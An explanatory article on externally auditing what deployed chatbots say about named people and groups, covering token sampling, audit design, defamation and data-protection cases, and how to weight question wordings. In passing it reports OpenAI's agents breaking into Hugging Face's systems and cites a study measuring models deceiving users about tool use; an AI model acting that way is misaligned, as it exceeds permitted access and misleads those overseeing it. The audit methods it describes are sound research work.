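# Auditing what deployed language models say about specific people and groups

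## What an outside audit of a chatbot's statements involves

An outside audit of a chatbot is a systematic test of its answers by someone independent of the company that runs it. The auditor sends the chatbot a set of questions, usually by script, records every answer, and counts how many contain the statement at issue, such as a claim that a particular man has a criminal record or that people of some nationality are dishonest. Researchers have tested landlords, employers and search engines in much the same way for decades. An added difficulty with chatbots is that the same one can give two different answers to the same question within a minute.

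### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and typically number in the tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model produces an answer. The model uses all the text it has received, including the user's question, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Another component, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete.

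The decoder can take the most probable token every time, in which case the answer never changes if everything else is held fixed. Chatbots usually draw each token at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities. The computer divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a random number in the interval and takes the token whose segment contains it.

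A setting called temperature, written T, controls how much room chance gets. It divides every score z before the conversion into a probability p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
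|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The last row matters most for an audit of false statements, because a false claim that appears only occasionally probably starts from one of the less likely tokens. The system denies the request in fewer than one in a thousand draws at the lowest temperature, about one in fifty at the middle one and one in thirteen at the highest, although the model's scores are the same at all three.

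Tokens sampled early in an answer also influence later ones. Once the answer contains the words "was convicted", the model computes every later probability based partly on those words, so a court, a year and a punishment become likely continuations. Two answers to the same question can therefore diverge at a single token, with one becoming an ordinary career summary and the other a criminal record.

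Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that an outside auditor will get the same answer to the same prompt every time. A provider processes many users' requests together, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that the make-up of each batch, the numerical precision of the hardware and the routing of the request can all shift the probabilities slightly before the model selects a token.

### The model and the deployed system

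Members of the public nearly always use a deployed system, which is the model plus everything the provider has built around it. The provider places hidden instructions ahead of the user's question to set the tone and rule out some topics. A search function fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input. Memory carries facts from a user's earlier conversations into later ones. Filters check the question or the finished answer and may block it. A result about the model alone therefore may not hold for the product in which a reader saw a false statement.

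Memory, one of these parts, can by itself change which sources a model cites. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 total trials, keeping the search results fixed and changing only a short note about the user in the system's memory. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. Hagar used an open-source framework because commercial products do not let researchers control memory this closely, so the results show that memory can have effects of this size but not how large the effects are in any product on the market.

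### What makes an audit external

Companies audit their own products, and customers audit suppliers. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "external" only for oversight by people with no direct employment or contractual tie to the organisation they examine. A consultancy that a company hires to review its chatbot is therefore not external, even if its work is called a "third-party audit". Academics, journalists and non-profit organisations do count as external. Raji and colleagues note that such groups' work is not conventionally considered auditing, but researchers who test algorithms call their own work auditing anyway.

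The more independent auditors are of a developer, the less access they usually have to its systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Someone who audits a chatbot's statements from outside, by contrast, is free to choose the questions and publish the findings but can see only the chatbot's answers.

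That handicap may matter less for counting statements than for other kinds of audit. Goyal and colleagues simulated three audit tasks while varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries and the computing power. Queries and computing power improved accuracy more than access did when the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to a different input as the real one, and at least some access was crucial for detecting whether a chatbot's reply was a lie. Counting false statements resembles the group comparison because both measure a property of outputs. The resemblance is loose, since the models in that task were 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, which are far simpler than a chatbot.

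### From paired applications to platform audits

The method comes from research on discrimination. *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018) defines an audit study as a field experiment in which a researcher randomly varies one or more characteristics of real or invented people and sends them out to see how others respond. In a paired test, two of these people apply to the same employer. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a hiring test with two résumés that show equal education and experience, one from "Emily" and one from "Lakisha". If employers across a large sample call Emily back more often, the name is the likely reason.

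Audit studies are older than the 1970s housing research by US government economists to which Sandvig and colleagues trace them. Oh and Yinger date the first paired tests in housing to the 1950s, when scholars ran them with community groups.

By the 2010s the party under test could be a program. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney looked at the advertisements Google showed beside people's names and found them 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black, according to course slides from Penn HCI. A year later Sandvig and colleagues proposed carrying the audit study over to online platforms in general, and described five designs:

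- obtain the platform's code and examine it;
- ask ordinary users what they see, or collect it from them;
- send the platform repeated automated queries;
- create sock-puppet accounts, which are false accounts with an invented profile, and compare what each one receives;
- recruit real people to act as testers.

They favoured recruiting people, in part because automated access could breach the platforms' terms and US computer-crime law. Audits of chatbots nonetheless rely on automated queries, sometimes with sock-puppet accounts, because typing hundreds of questions by hand is slow.

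A housing study tested many landlords to learn about landlords in general, whereas an audit of Google is meant to learn about that one company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected platform audits to resemble investigative reporting or a prosecution more than a survey, and expected the companies to fight them. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a later review that Sandvig co-wrote, describes algorithmically selected content as dynamic and ephemeral. A chatbot can give different answers even to the same question, so Hagar repeats each question and treats each run as one draw from a distribution.

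### A named person, a set of people, a social group

Audits of statements about people differ in their subject, and a result about one kind of subject does not carry over to another.

When auditing statements about a named person, the auditor counts how often answers contain a specific, checkable claim. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, probed eight models for 50 personal attributes, such as eye colour and field of work, using the names of famous people and names that belong to nobody. The models' outputs converged on one value much more often for famous people, but the models also gave some confident answers about nonexistent people. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, report that models would settle on "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a telephone number when they lacked specific evidence. An auditor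 can establish that a false claim appears, and how often, but outputs alone cannot show whether a model memorised a record, inferred the detail from cues such as the name itself, or fell back on what is common in the population.

To audit statements about a set of people, such as all candidates in an election, the auditor asks comparable questions about every member and reports a result for the set, such as how many of them attract false claims or which of them the system mentions at all. An average over the set can look harmless even when the result for one member is very bad. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used bots that imitated typical users in the days before the European Parliament and US presidential elections. The bots put long, conversational questions to chatbots and shorter ones to search engines, and some of the questions named parties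 and politicians. Auditors can also use a set to measure something other than error. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li, 2026), for example, measures how well models recognise names.

When the subject is a social group, there is often no single fact to check, so the auditor looks for a pattern in how the system portrays, for example, women or migrants. *StereoTales* (2026), a multilingual dataset built from open-ended model output, found harmful stereotypes across models and providers, and the language of the question affected which ones appeared. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of study from one that looks at how a system treats its own users. In its example, two users ask for help with a salary negotiation, and one gets assertive tactics while the other gets hedged suggestions. Neither answer says anything about a group,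 so an audit of statements would miss the difference. A system could do well on either test while failing the other.

### One screenshot and six hundred answers

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot sometimes falsely says that a certain accountant was convicted of fraud. A client sees the claim and sends the accountant a screenshot.

If the image is genuine, it shows that the statement appeared once. It doesn't show how often the statement appears, because nobody knows how many times people asked and got a clean answer. Suppose each answer is an independent draw. If 3% of answers contain the statement, someone who asks 25 times has about an even chance of seeing it at least once. If only 0.1% do, it takes about 700 attempts to have the same chance. The screenshot looks the same in both cases, and people seldom save clean answers. The provider's easiest rebuttal, that an employee asked once and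 got a clean answer, also shows very little, since at a rate of 3% that would happen 97 times in 100. Whether one appearance is legally enough depends on the legal claim the accountant brings.

To learn how often the chatbot makes the claim, the auditor writes 20 differently worded questions about the accountant. One might ask who the person is, another whether clients can trust them with a company's books. The auditor submits each question 30 times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Each submission is a run, for a total of 600 runs. The claim appears in 18 answers, or 3%.

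That percentage describes these 600 answers. The more important figure is the false-statement rate, the share of answers containing the claim across the questions people actually ask, and 18 in 600 may be a good or a poor estimate of it. The 18 answers could be spread over most of the wordings, or they could all come from one wording that produced the claim in 18 of its 30 runs while the other 19 wordings never did. Both patterns give 3%, but the risk to the accountant is very different in each.

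Staufer and colleagues recommend that an audit specify what kinds of statement it covers, what it can certify from outputs alone, what it will accept as adequate evidence, and what purpose the evidence is meant to serve. Readers otherwise fill the gaps with assumptions from neighbouring fields; some of theirs took a correct output as proof that the model had memorised it. The auditor also has to control, or at least record, whatever could make one answer differ from the next:

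- Sampling: the decoder draws tokens at random, so identical questions get different answers.
- Wording: a small change of phrasing shifts the probabilities.
- Computation: batching, routing and rounding alter the scores slightly from one request to another.
- Instructions and filters: the provider's hidden text and checks shape or block answers.
- The user: memory, account history and settings change what the model receives.
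- Search: the pages a system retrieves differ from day to day.
- Version: the provider may replace or adjust the model during the audit.
- Grading: two people may disagree on whether an answer contains the claim.

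## What courts and regulators need an audit to show

Whether 18 false answers in 600 help the accountant depends on what a court or regulator has to decide. If the only issue is whether the chatbot ever claimed that the accountant was convicted of fraud, one of the 18 answers is enough, provided it is genuine. If the issue is how many clients probably read the claim, the court needs the rate and also the number of people who asked. An auditor should therefore settle the target quantity before writing any questions. This is the exact fact or number the audit has to establish, and statisticians call it the estimand. Most legal disputes over chatbot statements call for at least one of these four:

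| Legal question | Where it usually matters | Target quantity | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system make the statement? | Defamation, injunctions, complaints about inaccurate personal data | At least one genuine answer containing the claim | The question, the full answer, the product, the date and everything else on the screen |
| How often does it make the statement? | The provider's care, the scale of the harm, damages | The false-statement rate over a stated set of questions | Repeated runs of many wordings, weighted by how often people use them |
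| Does it go on making the statement after notice? | Knowledge or recklessness, failure to correct, breach of a court order | The presence or rate of the same claim in answers dated after the notice | The date and text of the notice, and the same questions before and after it |
| Does it treat groups differently? | Discrimination and consumer-protection law | The difference between groups in the rate of a specified kind of statement | Matched questions that differ only in the group they name |

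Evidence for one of these quantities can be useless for another. Suppose the accountant complains to the provider and a colleague then asks the chatbot one more question. If the chatbot repeats the fraud claim, the complaint didn't eliminate it. But a single answer without the claim is almost no evidence that the complaint worked, because such an answer was likely even before it.

### What an audit can add to a defamation claim

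Defamation law protects people's reputations against false statements. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a 2025 Bloomberg Government article by two lawyers, lists four things a US plaintiff must prove: a false and defamatory factual claim, its publication, fault on the defendant's part, and damage.

Publication means only that the statement reached someone other than the person it is about. An audit is weak evidence of this because the plaintiff's own searches do not count, and some US courts reject claims over statements that the plaintiff arranged to elicit. All 600 of the accountant's runs could fall into that category. The runs can show what a client who typed the same question would probably have received, but the accountant still has to find a client who typed it.

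If a chatbot says that an accountant has a criminal conviction, court records settle whether the claim is false. The audit supplies the chatbot's exact words and the context in which they appeared. Judges ask whether a reasonable reader would have taken the words as a statement of fact, so a warning under the answer, a cited source or a phrase like "some reports suggest" can affect the outcome.

To establish fault, a private plaintiff usually has to prove negligence. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which the US Supreme Court defines as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. An auditor can observe a model's outputs but not what anyone at the company knew. Dated outputs can still show that the model kept repeating a false claim after the company received a letter about it, and the Bloomberg Government lawyers expect courts to treat inaction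 after notice as evidence of recklessness.

Evidence of damage comes mostly from people, such as a customer who cancelled or an employer who withdrew an offer. A rate measured by an audit helps to estimate how many others there may be. Some states relax the requirement to prove damage. In Delaware, certain accusations are defamation "per se", which means the plaintiff need not prove a specific financial loss, as Judge Meghan Adams explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

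Delaware law also requires that the statement refer to the plaintiff, which is one reason portrayals of whole groups seldom lead to defamation suits. A chatbot that calls the people of some country dishonest has normally not referred to any particular person. Discrimination law fits such complaints better because it already compares how groups fare, but a plaintiff would still have to connect an offensive answer to treatment that the law covers, such as a refusal of work or housing.

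### One answer and one sceptical reader

Mark Walters, a US radio host, sued OpenAI over a single conversation. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. In its summary, ChatGPT invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. In May 2025 a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: meaning, fault and damages.

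On meaning, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as stating actual facts. Riehl had read repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT produces made-up information, and found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would hallucinate, or invent statements. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, which applies no matter how careful the defendant was. Walters had offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher would take, according to the order as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. He also had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to avoid such errors industry-leading. The court treated Walters as a public figure and found no actual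 malice.

He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never requested a correction or retraction, according to the ABA Journal.

A measured rate of false accusations would have changed little of this, since Riehl still would not have believed the answer and Walters still would have had no loss. It might have mattered for negligence. If rival chatbots had made false accusations a tenth as often when asked the same questions, Walters would have had evidence to counter the expert's testimony, although he would still have had to show which precautions made the difference. According to Eric Goldman's blog, plaintiffs also face the difficulty that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it.

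Some lawyers read *Walters* as a warning to plaintiffs who can show only one answer. In *When ChatGPT Lies*, Pope and Levine-Patton (2026) call an isolated hallucination a hard case and advise plaintiffs to look for repeated false outputs, prior notice to the platform and a failure to correct. They described courts as sceptical of such claims in June 2026, but within three months judges in two other courts had let plaintiffs with that kind of evidence proceed.

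### Answers to an ordinary search

James Keene is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that four Overviews in May and June 2025 each contained a different false claim: that he was serving life for multiple convictions, that he was serving life for the murders of three women, that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", and that he was in prison for life in Butner, North Carolina. Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that, he says, did not contain the false claim.

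On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, let the case go forward on all of these statements except the one about drug trafficking. Google relied on *Walters*. In passages quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Durkin replied that Riehl had deliberately sought out a chatbot and received many signs that its output was unreliable, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for facts. Durkin also rejected the argument that a link to a correct source undoes a false summary, because many users would have no reason to click on it.

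Google also argued that all AI Overviews carry a warning that they "may include mistakes". Keene's lawyers said that no warning appeared in the test searches they had run. Durkin treated this as a factual dispute and left it for later. The test searches amount to a very small external audit, and the dispute about them is a good reason for an auditor to save the whole screen along with the answer.

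Keene's search terms may matter as much as the answers. Three of the Overviews followed the net-worth search, and the one about Butner followed "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". People commonly search for both things about someone whose life became a television series. If the false claims had appeared only after a leading question such as "How many people did Jimmy Keene kill?", Google could have argued that hardly anyone would see them.

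Keene says that he complained to Google on 27 May 2025, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time. On 14 October 2026 he filed an amended complaint with newer statements. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) gives the dates and wording that he alleges:

- 15 June 2026: Keene "is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina";
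- 8 July 2026: he is a "successful drug/gun dealer";
- 27 September 2026: he is a "former drug-dealing kingpin";
- 28 September 2026: he received ten years in 1996 for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy".

No court has yet ruled on these additions, and Google had not responded to them when Bot Mutiny reported on the filing. Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a kingpin. If the quotations are accurate, the Butner statement is the best evidence of persistence, because it repeats a claim from 2025 and appeared about a year after he complained. The "kingpin" and gun-dealing claims differ from the ones he is known to have reported. They may show that Google's system keeps making errors about him, but Google can answer that nobody had told it about those errors. The September statement about his sentence is even harder to classify, because Keene did receive a ten-year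 sentence, for a drug conspiracy.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a different kind of evidence in its own suit against Google, lost customers. It noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. The company alleges that former customers explained they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. A letter served with the complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

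So far the courts have decided only which court should hear the case. Google received the complaint on 14 March 2025 and tried to move the case to federal court, where the copy of Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) has a filing date of 9 June. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had acted too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), and the case went back to the state court in Ramsey County. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a review of five AI defamation disputes by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, had found no ruling on the merits of this one by 15 November 2026. An audit begun now could show whether the claim still appears, but not what an Overview displayed to those customers in 2024.

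### A chatbot's account of itself

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products. The statements, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, include claims that he committed rape, that he has a criminal conviction and, on four days, that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true. Starbuck alleges that he gave Google notice before any of the 22 statements were made, in letters that its legal department received on 31 July and 12 August.

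On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. She had not seen the letters, but reasoned that they might have identified the same statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's outputs. A Delaware plaintiff has to establish no more than that at this stage. The court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks whether success is possible, whereas federal courts ask whether it is plausible. The judge therefore has not decided any disputed fact in Starbuck's favour.

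Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on the chatbot's own output. He says Google's AI generated a count of 2,843,917 unique users who had received false information about him, and a description of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The user count would help prove publication, and the bias would help prove actual malice. Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to believe the AI's statements about itself while rejecting its statements about his criminal record. Google also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the AI's statements about itself.

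Adams let both allegations stand because rejecting them would have meant drawing inferences in Google's favour before either side had produced evidence. She thought it possible that the system tracks its users and had counted them correctly, and also that it can examine its own programming and accurately report what it finds. She called the theory sensational and left it to be re-examined after discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

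At trial Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, and the chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence of that. A model generates a user count by sampling tokens, as it does all its text. Unless Google gave the model its usage records as input, the model had no data on which to base the count. The figure's seven exact digits do not make it more credible, because a model can generate a precise number as easily as a round one.

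More fundamentally, the bias claim is poor evidence of actual malice because the plaintiff must eventually prove the state of mind of the individuals responsible for the publication. Even if the chatbot could inspect its own parameters perfectly, it could detect at most a tendency to disparage Starbuck, not whether an engineer intended that tendency or it came from hostile articles in the training data. The chatbot would have a basis for stating the reason only if someone had written it down in text the model had received.

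An auditor can measure how much the confession is worth. Evidence favours a theory to the extent that it is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false:

strength of the evidence = P(confession if the bias was engineered) / P(confession if it was not)

To estimate the denominator, the auditor asks the chatbot the same questions about control names, people included for comparison because nobody suspects Google of being biased against them. If the chatbot produces a confession of engineered bias against 20 out of 50 of them, the denominator is about 0.4. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.5. A judge who had put the chance of deliberate engineering at 10% before hearing the confession about Starbuck should then raise it to no more than about 22%. If the chatbot never produced such a confession about anyone else, the one about Starbuck would deserve more attention,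 though it might still reflect something peculiar in the training data about him.

A chatbot may have a real basis for one kind of self-description. It can sometimes repeat the provider's hidden instructions, because they are part of the text it receives. If it produced the same instruction about Starbuck word for word in many fresh conversations, his lawyers would have a good reason to demand that Google hand over the original document, which would then be the evidence.

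The Starbuck complaint also groups several products together. Adams uses "Google AI" for all of them, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. Starbuck cites Bard's answers from 2023 to show what Google knew, but he is not suing over them. Adams allowed him to cite them partly because Google later combined Bard with Gemini, its current chatbot. An audit of Gemini today would reveal very little about what Bard said in 2023.

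### Accuracy under data-protection law

European data-protection law lets people challenge inaccurate data about themselves without proving damage to their reputation. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever controls the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives individuals the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified. The controller must also be able to show that it complies.

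In March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb relied on the accuracy duty in a complaint to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included correct details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes does not excuse a provider from the duty of accuracy.

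A single saved answer is strong evidence here, because the Regulation sets no threshold for how many people must see an inaccuracy, and the correct details make it hard to argue that ChatGPT was describing some other Holmen. Frequency still matters in deciding whether the provider took "every reasonable step". A provider could more easily argue that it had complied if it had cut such errors to one answer in a million than if it had left them at one in twenty.

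Rectification raises questions about persistence and about what exactly has to be corrected. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had gained web search and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintained that the false information might remain in the model. An outside auditor can test whether the claim still reaches users, but its absence from answers doesn't prove that the model no longer contains it. OpenAI's removal procedure also addresses what reaches users. People can ask the company to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, but according to 報新聞, it reviews these requests case by case and doesn't promise to grant them.

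### One question put to six chatbots

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta threatening action under consumer-protection law. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and Bailey complained that three of the chatbots had put Donald Trump last. He wrote to Microsoft even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to give a ranking. He called the answers misleading and demanded internal documents on whether the companies had deliberately shaped what their chatbots said.

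If the website reported the answers accurately, three products each produced this ranking once. That may be reason enough to question a company, because an investigator can start with much less evidence than a court needs to reach a finding. But one answer from each chatbot does not show how it usually responds, just as the client's screenshot could not show how often the accountant is accused.

Agreement among three chatbots is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If the five that answered had each ranked the presidents at random, at least three would have put the same president last about 29% of the time. They would have agreed on one particular president, chosen in advance, about 6% of the time. Chatbots do not rank presidents at random, but a systematic tendency could come from widely read articles about the presidents as well as from a decision by the company.

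Bailey's accusation amounted to one of unequal treatment, and testing that requires a comparison. An auditor would ask about several subjects besides antisemitism, vary the order of the names, repeat every question and decide beforehand what pattern would count as bias. A ranking is still largely a matter of opinion, so the auditor could show that a chatbot consistently favours some presidents over others, but not that it had said anything false.

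### Whether one answer is enough

Traditional defamation law gives considerable support to a plaintiff who has only a single answer from a model. A newspaper that falsely calls an accountant a fraudster cannot defend itself by showing that the rest of the edition was accurate. Courts consider the statement and who received it, and all the harm can come through one reader, such as the accountant's largest client.

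A court in Munich took a similar approach in 2026, issuing a temporary injunction against Google for two publishing companies. Users who searched for one of the companies together with the word "scam" were shown an AI Overview stating that it was known for dubious business practices. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other firms, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, which adds that Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that the court treated the Overview as Google's own content and held the company directly responsible. The publishers had already sent a cease-and-desist letter and received no adequate response. Someone who mainly wants a statement to stop may therefore need only one genuine answer containing it, a clear notice to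 the company, and a later answer that repeats it.

The first reason to measure how often a model makes false statements about people is that the rate helps show whether its provider was at fault. Every current language model makes some false statements about people, so if a single one proved negligence, no provider could offer a chatbot without being negligent. The Georgia court rejected that result in *Walters*. When the question is whether a provider took reasonable care, it matters a great deal whether the false claim appears in one answer out of ten or one out of a million, and whether competitors do better.

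Rates also help establish how much harm was done. In England a claimant must show serious harm to reputation, and Tedone expects this to be difficult when answers vary between users and nobody knows how many people received the false one. Suppose 2,000 people a year ask a chatbot about the accountant. If the false-statement rate is 3%, about 60 of them receive the fraud claim, and if it is 0.1%, about two do. But if all 18 false answers in the audit came from a single wording that only one real user in a thousand uses, then about two people a year would use that wording and about one of them would receive the claim, even though the audited rate is still 3%. An outside auditor can estimate how often the claim follows each wording, but only the provider's logs can show how many people ask about the accountant and what share of them use each wording. A court may have to order the release of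 those logs.

The remedy can also depend on how often a model produces a false claim. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT's answers stated that he had gone to prison in a bribery scandal that he had in fact exposed. He later dropped the matter, mainly because of the cost. By then, according to 報新聞, a newer version of ChatGPT described him differently, while the older one returned an error message when asked about him. An error message stops the false claim but also withholds everything true about the person. That may be reasonable when most answers accuse someone of a crime, but it may do a mayor seeking re-election more harm than good when only one answer in 100,000 does.

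## Choosing the people, the questions and the comparison names

The accountant's 3% is an average over 20 wordings that the auditor chose, and another 20 might have given a very different figure. For the result to apply outside the audit, the auditor has to specify the question population, meaning the set of questions the result is about and how often people ask each one.

A usable definition of the set of questions covers who is asking, which product they use, in what language and during what period. For the accountant, the set could be the questions that prospective clients ask about them in English, in the free version of the chatbot, over one year. The auditor sorts these questions into kinds, such as requests for background, questions about fees and questions about honesty, and estimates how common each kind is. The auditor then draws several wordings of each kind, at random if a collection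 of real questions is available. When combining the results, the auditor weights each kind by its estimated share of the questions.

### Where the questions come from

The best source is the provider's own logs, but outsiders can rarely get them. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they typed. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind, but warns that heavy users dominate it and that nobody knows the users' demographics. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) adds that its contents depend on which models were on offer and when. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge spikes late in the collection to prompts built on identical templates, for tasks such as translation, rather than to human conversation. It therefore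 used only conversations from before September 2024.

Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from a demonstration site where visitors chose among models. According to *RAW* (2026), it has no dates or user identifiers, so an auditor can't tell whether a thousand similar questions came from a thousand people or from one.

Removing duplicates can distort the frequencies. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) keeps at most five WildChat prompts from any group with the same first 100 characters, which works well for a varied sample. But questions like "Who is [name]?" are short and alike, so in an audit of statements about people the same rule could discard the most common wordings. Where a log identifies users, keeping one copy of each prompt per user is safer.

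In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much accuracy an auditor loses by using WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT conversations. They took real conversations up to a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared how often it misbehaved with how often it did so after release. Estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, and estimates from WildChat by 2.44. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools, so the factors may differ for false claims about people.

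Public logs are unlikely to contain a question about a particular accountant, but an auditor can take the phrasing from questions about other people, replacing each name with a blank and counting how often each wording occurs.

Search data can be more specific. Google Search Console, a free tool for website owners, would show the accountant which searches brought up the firm's site, although it leaves out queries that very few people typed. For an audit of AI Overviews, these searches are close to the questions people really ask, because the same searches trigger the overviews. They are a weaker guide to what people ask chatbots, where questions tend to be longer and users can ask follow-ups.

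*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) treats asking users directly as the gold standard and suggests the sample prompts that companies publish as a fallback. But a company's samples show recommended uses and are unlikely to include a question about somebody's criminal record. People surveyed may not admit what they would really type, and the examples in the survey can steer them. One practitioner interviewed for *WeAudit* (2025) had noticed that users who saw a few fixed examples often ran audits resembling them. A better survey would tell people that they are about to hire an accountant and ask what they would type, before showing them any wording.

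Auditors can also write the questions themselves. Templates make comparisons easy because the wording is identical for every person, but they reflect what the auditor already suspects and don't show how often people ask each question. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) started with 2,700 Reddit posts about health and finance, kept those that asked for advice, and used GPT-4o to write general questions from them. Two researchers chose the final set. The topics came from real people, but the researchers acknowledge that the model's wording may add biases of its own. For an audit of one named person, it is probably most practical to word the questions with templates and weight them using a survey or search data.

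### Neutral and leading questions

"Who is X?" is a neutral question, while "What was X convicted of?" is leading because it assumes a conviction and prompts the model to supply the details. Some questions fall in between, such as "Has X ever been in trouble with the law?", which raises the subject of crime but lets the model answer "no".

Suppose that 15 of the auditor's 20 wordings were neutral and five were leading, and that the 18 false answers were distributed like this:

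| Kind of question | Wordings | Runs | False answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15 | 450 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Leading | 5 | 150 | 16 | 10.7% |
| All, pooled | 20 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% |

The pooled rate is right only if a quarter of real questions are leading, as a quarter of the auditor's were. To estimate the rate for real users, the auditor multiplies the rate for each kind of question by that kind's share of real questions and adds the results. If 95% of real questions are neutral:

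false-statement rate = (0.95 × 0.44%) + (0.05 × 10.67%) ≈ 0.96%

That is about 1%, a third of the pooled figure. If 2,000 people a year ask about the accountant, about 19 of them receive the fraud claim, not the 60 implied by the pooled figure, and 11 of the 19 asked a leading question. The combined rate is sensitive to the share of leading questions. It would be 0.5% if they made up 1% of questions and 1.5% if they made up 10%. An auditor who isn't sure of the shares should publish the two rates separately and show the combined rate for several plausible mixes. The neutral rate is also uncertain because it is based on only two false answers, and another 450 neutral runs could easily produce none or four. A confidence interval would show this uncertainty.

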